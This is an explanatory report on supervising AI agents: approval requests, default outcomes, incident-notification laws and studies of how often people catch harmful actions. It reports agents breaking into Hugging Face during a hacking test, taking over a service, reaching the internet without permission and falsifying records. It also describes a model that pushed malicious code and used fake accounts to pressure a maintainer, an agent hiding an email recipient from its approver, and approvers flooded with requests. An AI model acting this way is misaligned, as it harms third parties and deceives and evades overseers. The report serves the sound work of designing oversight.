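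After the agent has worked for a while, the guardian compares its record with the agenda. Besides the declined student meetings, Baum and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly forwards an unpublished manuscript. Each time it has a decent reason, because the correspondent is a fellow researcher who asked for the text, and the text bears on their discussion. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating more widely than the leader would ever have allowed. When she reads the record, she realizes she holds a stricter view of confidentiality than she had written down, and she revises the agenda.

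The leader can apologise to the students and offer them new meetings, but she cannot recall the manuscripts. Revising the agenda after inspection works well for mistakes that are tolerable once. Irreversible actions need a boundary or an approval requirement from the start, even if that makes the first version of the agenda too strict. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft in simulated runs, which might reveal some of these cases before they do harm.

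The leader should inspect the agent's work at several intervals. She might look over completed work each day, check for patterns every month, and rewrite the agenda when her job changes. Her revisions have to reach the agent promptly, or the next inspection will cover behaviour under the old agenda.

All this takes time, and Baum and colleagues accept that the scheme will fail if the guardian gets no support. They also warn of an "illusion of control", in which a well-written agenda and regular inspections satisfy an auditor but don't change what the agent does. Their account covers a single human guardian and does not extend to several people who share the job, an institution acting as guardian, or agents that negotiate with one another.

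Agents may also be unable to apply such an agenda. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on tidy ethical vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts in a noisy situation. An instruction to "ask me if this seems sensitive" depends on that ability. The clinic would do better to state its most important conditions in terms that separate software can check, such as a new bank account or a recipient outside the supplier list, and keep the vaguer instructions as an extra layer.

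### What a usable request contains

Suppose the agent wants to pay the $20,000 invoice and sends the manager a message that reads "Paying this month's vaccine invoice. OK?" The message is true, and useless. A better request would contain the following:

- the effect: $20,000 to an account ending in 3307, which the clinic has never paid before;
- the reason for asking: the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, after an email;
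- the alternatives: pay now, hold the payment and telephone the supplier, or reject the invoice;
- the default: without an answer by Friday at 4 p.m., the payment stays on hold and the request goes to the deputy manager.

The effect shown to the guardian should be derived from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it. In tests from October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models from nine companies approve or refuse an agent's requests, 23 of them harmful and 11 harmless. The models judged each request from the agent's description and, separately, from a card that other software had generated from the proposed action. They caught 30 percent of the harmful actions from the descriptions and 98 percent from the cards. In one case, a user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient that its description left out. All 15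 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

The cards also caused more wrong refusals. The models refused none of the harmless actions when shown the agent's description, but 16 percent when shown the card. Most of these refusals were over dummy text used in place of real messages, and without them the figure would be about 2 percent. Showing approvers more detail gives them more to object to, so the details have to look the way they expect.

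The approvers in these tests were language models or simple programs with assumed error rates, not people, so 98 percent is not a suitable value for a human guardian in the decision rule. The experiments do establish that an approver, human or not, cannot catch the harmful part of an action if the description leaves it out.

It is less clear whether the agent's own explanation should appear beside the facts. When simulated approvers compared the card with the task, the card cut the success rate of attacks from 54 percent to 3 percent. For simulated approvers who believed the agent's text whenever they could see it, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which lowered the rate to 5 percent. The language models mostly ignored the explanation when they had the facts. Shavit and colleagues recommend showing an agent's reasoning to give context, and a manager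 may well need to know why the agent proposes to pay early. A sensible compromise is to show the facts first and the explanation below them, labelled as the agent's own.

The approval must also apply only to the action on the card. European payment rules offer a precedent: they require the code that a payer enters to be tied to a particular amount and payee. But in four of the eight agent approval mechanisms where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this, the action could change between approval and execution. The software should also make sure that the guardian is the person answering. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of attacks on agents, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times it took the answer from the person who had requested the reset, even though that person was not its owner.

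Guardians need options besides yes and no, because often neither is the best answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers two forms of approval for agents built on its Bedrock service. The first returns the function's name and input values for a yes or no. The second sends the whole proposed action to the customer's application, which can change the values before the action is carried out. With the second form, a manager could correct an order for 500 boxes to 50 instead of refusing it and starting again. With either form, the customer's programmers have to turn the function names into language the manager can understand.

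A guardian also needs context that the agent may lack. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which players judged commands from a coding agent. Players disputed several of the answers. One command read a settings file, which is harmless for most programmers but exposes the passwords of those who keep them there. The game is weak evidence of how people behave at work, but the disputed answers show why a request should state any fact the decision depends on.

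It may help to ask the guardian to approve a plan instead of its individual steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and many of the rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

### If nobody answers

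Each request needs a default outcome in case the guardian is ill, asleep or busy. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, documentation for software that runs long tasks, gives an example in which the agent cancels a risky action if the human refuses it or does not answer in time. Cancelling is the right default for a payment to an unfamiliar account, because the worst result of waiting is usually a late fee.

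Doing nothing would be the wrong default for an urgent vaccine order. Under Anthropic's guidance for Claude, an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and the same is true of inaction by an agent. If the clinic is about to run out, the default might be to order one week's supply from the usual vendor and pass the larger decision to the deputy. The guardian should choose such defaults when she writes the agenda, since the agent would otherwise have to choose them when nobody is available to check.

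*AI Agents Under EU Law* and Auth0, a company that sells login and authorisation software, both propose that the agent continue with other tasks until the guardian answers. It is hard, however, to know which tasks do not depend on the held action. The glove order seems unrelated to the vaccine invoice, but if both draw on the same monthly budget, a week of small orders could leave too little to pay the invoice when the manager approves it. The software should reserve the money while she decides. Her approval should also expire, so that a yes on Monday cannot authorise a payment the following month.

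### Keeping requests and notifications few

Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce repeated requests. Wang and colleagues object that these permissions only widen, because nothing narrows them. Kodathala and colleagues built software that fixes the recipient, caps the amount and sets an expiry date for each standing permission. Even with these limits, one careless approval also covers later actions. When a simulated approver said yes without reading 30 percent of the time, the option therefore raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 30 to 70 percent. The clinic could safely offer the button for gloves, but not for new bank accounts.

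The agent should not be able to win approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven agent tools where they could measure it. Their own software merges identical requests, allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduce the problem, but flooding a simulated human with requests still succeeded about half the time.

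A notification should begin with what the guardian can still change and by when: "Vaccine order cancelled; you can reinstate it until 5 p.m. tomorrow." A weekly summary should group actions so that patterns stand out, for example by listing all refusals by type of correspondent or all spending by supplier. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the step that mattered, and that the system that acted may also write the account that justifies its actions. The figures in the summary should therefore come from the log. If the agent reports that it paid every invoice on time, the manager should be able to see the bank's record of the payments beside that claim.

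## When must authorities and affected people be told?

A guardian who discovers that her agent has harmed somebody may have to tell a regulator, the company that built the agent or the person it harmed. The rules that decide this are called a notification regime. Each regime specifies a trigger (the event that creates the duty), a sender, a recipient, a deadline and the required content. Legislators wrote several existing regimes to deal with stolen data or disorderly markets, and these cover agents mostly by coincidence.

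| Regime and start | Trigger | Sender | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73; in practice December 2027 | Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | Draft template; the first report may be incomplete |
| EU AI Act, Article 26; December 2027 | Serious incident | Deployer | Provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | "Immediately" | Not fixed |
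| California, SB 53; January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Date, why it qualifies, plain description, any internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act; January 2027 | Safety incident with a frontier model | Frontier developer | New York State | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34; May 2018 | Personal data breach | Organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | 72 hours; people "without undue delay" | What happened, likely consequences, remedies, a contact |
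| Delegated Regulation 2017/589; January 2018 | Unanticipated trading by an algorithm | The firm's monitoring system | Staff who monitor trading | 5 seconds | Enough to identify the activity |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

If the clinic's hiring agent rejects nearly every applicant over fifty, the clinic has probably broken EU law against age discrimination at work. That could be a "serious incident" under the Act, because the definition includes infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It also covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

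Under Article 26 of the Act, the clinic must then immediately inform the software company, followed by any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the company does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the clinic (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

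The software company has its own deadline under the European Commission's *Article 73*. It must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. But it must inform the authority before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This could be awkward with agents, because the obvious response to a misbehaving agent is to rewrite its instructions or replace its model.

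The deployer's duty starts with the rest of Article 26, but the start date of Article 73 is less clear. Read literally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not postpone. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the rules that define them. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, apply the postponed dates to incident reports too. That must be right in practice, since no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

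The Act does not require lesser incidents to be reported, according to draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued in September. If the manager notices the pattern before any rejection goes out, there may be no serious incident to report. The deployer's separate duty to report a risk may still apply, so the Act can require a report before any harm occurs, at least for high-risk systems.

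### Developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

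California requires developers to report some incidents even when no one has been hurt. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Early reports are meant to give governments time to intervene before an incident grows into a catastrophe, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Every three months, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

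New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours for reporting, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills. Neither law requires anything of the clinic or its manager, even if her agent runs on a frontier model.

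### Breaches of personal data

The reporting rules most likely to affect an ordinary guardian are those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier the names of patients waiting for a vaccine, it has disclosed personal data without authorisation. The clinic then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only where the risk is high.

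The GDPR is also the only regime in the table that requires anyone to tell the affected people. If the breach is likely to put them at high risk, the clinic must tell them in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be and whom to contact. The clinic must also record every breach, including those too minor to report, and a regulator can inspect that record later.

Under the GDPR, it does not matter whether a person or an agent sent the email. But if the agent makes another kind of mistake, such as paying $20,000 to a fraudster or cancelling the vaccine order, the data protection authority must be told only if somebody's personal data was involved.

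### Alerts within five seconds

Algorithms have traded on stock markets for decades, much faster than anyone could approve each order. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 therefore provides for people to intervene after trading has begun. Investment firms in the EU must monitor their algorithms in real time during trading hours. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control function independent of the trader do this, and the monitoring system must alert them within five seconds of the relevant event.

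The alert is useful because the rules also give staff the means to act on it:

- a "kill" function cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately;
- the firm can identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order;
- a strategy that has run a set number of times switches off until a designated person restarts it;
- the firm tests its emergency contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours.

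The five-second limit applies only to the alert, and staff must then respond "in a timely manner".

The 2012 software failure at the US trading firm Knight Capital shows why the regulation covers more than the alert. On 1 August, faulty software at the firm sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened. Nobody acted on the emails, which had not been designed as alerts.

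Much of this regime could apply to general agents. The clinic could make every payment traceable to its origin, switch the agent off after a set number of similar orders, and check that the manager's deputy answers the phone on a Sunday. A second monitor who does not depend on the agent's success would also help, though a small clinic may not have the staff for one.

The trigger is much harder to copy. A trading order consists of a price, a quantity and a few other standard fields, so software can compare it with a limit. Exchanges also signal disorder themselves, such as when circuit breakers halt trading after sharp price movements. An email that accuses a supplier of shipping expired vaccines has no comparable limit or signal. Stopping an action is also less effective, because a kill function can withdraw an order that nobody has accepted, but a recipient may read an email within a minute.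 The five-second rule suits an agent's payments and bulk actions, where a number can set off the alert. It would work for messages to people only if the agent held them back first.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, and the agents were looking for help with the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. Those on Hugging Face's side come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

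| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages through an internal OpenAI service and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service and shut it down |
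| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to the service's developer, JFrog | OpenAI and JFrog; cyber tests resume the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion that week; OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Police and the public know of it, but not who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still does not know |
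| 19 July | A further alert sounds at OpenAI | Responders link it to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

Once OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later. The delay came earlier, when the warnings did not reach people who understood them. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see why the agents' messages to one another mattered, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main takeaways that the company did not know about the attack.

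OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report an investigation by the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, makes clear that the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

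### Would any regime have required a report?

The length of the deadline matters much less than what counts as discovering an incident. If the clock started on 20 July, a 15-day limit would have made no difference, since OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on the 21st. If it started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 12 July, during the break-in. If it started on 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in.

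Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been in operation, because an experimental model in a company's own test is not a high-risk system on the market. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models are more relevant, because they require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission, according to Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. Under a voluntary code on how to comply, this duty covers a model's whole life, including the time before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed the code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the one that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It is debatable whether the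 break-in was a reportable incident for either model.

Because nobody was killed or injured, whether California's law applies depends on its clause about deception. The agents did try to mislead somebody. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small-scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents' main target was the test's automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could argue that the agents did not deceive the developer, and that their behavior did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could reply that the clause is meant for agents that hack another company while falsifying their own records. The regulator's argument is better, though it is uncomfortable that the answer depends on whom the agents meant to deceive.

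If the agents had reached the personal data of people in Europe, the GDPR would have required Hugging Face, as the organisation holding the data, to report the attack within 72 hours, even though it did not know the source.

The trading rules do not legally apply to the incident, but their approach suits it best. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but no single person received both, knew about the messages seen in May, and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI has since announced a more centralised incident response, which is a sensible fix.

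OpenAI also told people it was not clearly obliged to tell. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of those services. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about disclosure standards. The timing does raise such questions, because Hugging Face gave its first notice five days before OpenAI did.

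### The test that reached a real software project

The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), described the episode and said that no harm had resulted. The institute had made some disclosures by September, when *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) used them to compare such incidents.

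No regime in the table clearly required a report. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm. California's deception clause covers models that deceive their developer, but the person deceived here was a volunteer maintainer with no connection to Anthropic or the institute. The maintainer still had the most obvious need to know, because only they could reject the code and disregard the fake accounts.

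The institute also replayed the scenario, this time telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model's answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Notification rules therefore cannot rely on an agent to stop and alert somebody whenever it can recognise harm.

### Harm counts, significance does not

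The regimes that require an organisation to notify outsiders are triggered by harm, a data breach or a sign of unusual danger, not by a significant action in itself. The clinic's agent could cancel the vaccine order, promise a supplier a two-year contract and accuse another supplier of fraud, all in one afternoon, without creating a duty to notify any authority. The suppliers would learn of these actions from the agent's messages, but the patients might never hear why the vaccine had run out.

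None of these laws is aimed at private individuals either. The AI Act leaves out private users, the American laws cover frontier developers, and the trading rules cover investment firms. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover publishing other people's details on the open internet. A hobbyist whose agent posts about named strangers may therefore have duties under the GDPR, but the duty to report arises only if there has been a breach of security. MJ Rathbun's operator, whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, would probably have had nothing to report under any of these laws.

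Voluntary practice has a similar gap. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during a security test in May 2026. Raftari reports that the organisations were notified, but that Google reportedly made no public disclosure at first because it judged that they had not been damaged. Not telling the public on those grounds is defensible, but leaving Google to judge whether its own agent had caused damage is less satisfactory.

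Deadlines that run from awareness also fail when an organisation does not look for incidents, because it never becomes aware of them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. According to Raftari, it later found a fourth, from January, in sessions the review had left out, and disclosed it in September. The affected parties had waited about eight months, although Anthropic had missed no deadline that runs from awareness.

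### The case for wider reporting

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for reporting near misses, because it included several. In May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. But if OpenAI had noticed and reported it, Hugging Face would have learned two months before the attack that another company's agents were using its customers' accounts.

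METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the METR report posted on the forum LessWrong, would make outside investigations compulsory above a set level of severity. The reader's model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and does not let the airline edit its findings.

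**Overload** is the most practical objection. If 100,000 businesses each reported five significant actions a week, a regulator would receive 26 million reports a year and read almost none. Even a single incident can produce more material than people can handle. Hugging Face analysed over 17,000 recorded events with the help of AI, and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Several laws can also require reports of the same event. The AI Act reduces this duplication by requiring providers in sectors with equivalent rules to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

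The risk of overload is a reason to choose carefully who is told what. Records of every significant action can stay with the deployer, as records of minor data breaches do under the GDPR. The authority needs to be told only about serious harm and failed safeguards. The affected person should be told about any unauthorized action an agent took against their systems, money or reputation, even if it did no measurable damage. These notices would not overload any one recipient, because each goes to the person affected, who has a reason to read it.

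**Faster notices can also be less accurate.** When Hugging Face issued its first notice, it could not name the attacker or rule out harm to customers. A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the correct level of certainty for a first notice. Article 73 follows the same idea by allowing an incomplete initial report. Details of an unrepaired flaw can wait, since a customer can change a password without knowing how an intruder obtained it.

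**Self-incrimination** is harder to deal with, because a notice can also be used as evidence against the company that gives it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI had by then published a detailed account of the warnings it missed. Another company might conclude that it is safer to publish less, or not to investigate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgment calls in drafting their own report, though they stand by their conclusions.

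Compulsory reporting partly solves this, because a company cannot gain an advantage by staying silent if it and its rivals must all report. The law can also limit how others use a report. German data protection law bars the use of a breach notice in proceedings for fines against the person who had to send it, unless that person consents. In American aviation, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Neither arrangement prevents victims from suing over the harm itself, and they should keep that right.

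For private guardians, the rules for car accidents are a better model than those for frontier developers. A driver who dents a parked car must typically leave a name and contact details. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident, rejecting the objection that it forced them to incriminate themselves. A similar rule could require a guardian who learns that their agent has harmed a stranger to tell that person what the agent did and how to reach someone who can stop it. If the guardian has good reason to stay anonymous, the platform could pass on the message. Sending such a message would have taken MJ Rathbun's operator a few minutes.

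## Do people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

Whether a request for approval is worth making depends on c, the guardian's chance of catching a harmful action. Anthropic measured c at 13.6 percent, which is discouraging. In another experiment, people with no software background refused about 60 percent of the actions they should have refused. The requests in the two experiments were very different, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

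### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

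Of the 1,053 testers asked to approve a harmful command, 143 refused, or 14 percent. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
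| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company might have a person review commands after the software does, hoping the person will catch some that the software misses. In this experiment, that would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The software's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The later group may include more people who click without reading, because they get through more requests. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. The early figure is more worrying, because about five in six of those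 testers approved the command before they had much reason to be tired.

The testers also had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and they may reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. A guardian looking at her own bank account would probably do better than 13.6 percent, though nobody has shown how much better.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the software refused in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, none of this is enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests, but points out that the software missed 11 percent of the harmful commands.

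### Why approving 97 percent of requests proves little

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is not enough evidence to establish it.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect guardian refuses only those 10 and so approves 99.9 percent. A guardian who catches only 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests, and refuses nothing else, approves 99.99 percent. Their approval rates are almost identical, although the second guardian is close to useless. Real users refuse 3 percent of requests, or 300 in 10,000. If danger is this rare, they must refuse nearly all of those for other reasons, such as a clumsy way of doing the job. The same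 would be true of the 39 percent of plans that users reject.

Doctors have had the same problem with prescribing software, which warns them about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. They attributed this to alert fatigue, since so many of the alerts were trivial, irrelevant or repeated. They also concluded that overriding an alert may often be justified. It is reasonable for a doctor to dismiss a warning about a combination that the patient has taken safely for years, but doing so may form a habit that is dangerous when a warning is serious.

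Measuring whether people pay attention to approval requests requires knowing which requests were bad. Anthropic tried to identify these in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded each session for serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review.

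Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects with something at stake. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The 6.3 percent figure also doesn't apply to ordinary sessions, which the safety systems had no reason to flag.

### When people refused most of what they should

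*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks.

One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action after reading a plain description of it, including the money, data or recipient involved. They refused 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision on average.

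Their refusals followed a sensible pattern. Seventy-nine percent refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. About two-thirds refused to let it buy a $25 lounge pass, add $12 of travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet, or read bank transactions or private messages. Only 12 percent refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't asked for either but which seemed helpful.

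The participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. They were reading about money and messages rather than computer commands, and they had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do, so permissions were on their minds. Most importantly, more than a third of the requests went too far. People tend to miss rare things more often, and an agent at work is likely to make far fewer bad requests than Yan's did. The 60 percent is therefore best taken as what a guardian can manage under favourable conditions.

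Yan also tested a way to reduce the number of requests. Each of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18.

This group approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything. A human had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. People who have written "ask" may feel that they have already taken the precaution, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

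The comparison has weaknesses. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, whose members saw an action only if their own rule called for a request. A day of 18 actions is too short to tire people much, so fewer requests may still help over a long week. But Kodathala and colleagues' argument for asking selectively depends on a simulated approver who pays more attention when there are fewer requests, and Yan's participants did not behave that way.

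### Automation bias is not the same as fatigue

Approval fatigue builds up with repetition. Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, is the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and it can affect the first request as much as the fiftieth. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents encourage both, because users have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the information they need arrives faster than they can read it.

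Mitchell and colleagues also revive an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 and called an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. If the clinic's agent handles every order for two years, the manager may no longer know what a normal vaccine invoice looks like. Mitchell and colleagues base their position on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and do not report an experiment.

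In a laboratory study, people missed errors even without a long run of requests to tire them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the task's checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

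Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A guardian may therefore miss a defect while feeling sure that she has checked properly, and asking whether she is confident won't reveal the mistake.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the longer time went to fixing the defect rather than finding it. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but it makes sense that understanding the work matters more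 for a guardian than understanding the agent.

The participants also improved, from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Fatigue would have lowered the figure. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are too small to do more than suggest an effect.

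This evidence comes from people checking finished work, which gives them more time and more to look at than a permission request does. They are unlikely to do better when a request shows them only a single line of code and an approval button.

### What developers do on their own projects

Usage records cover real work, but they rarely show whether a person made the right decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted more. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, reporting the same figures, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

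Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists. Experienced users evidently keep steering their agents, but they might not catch a dangerous command.

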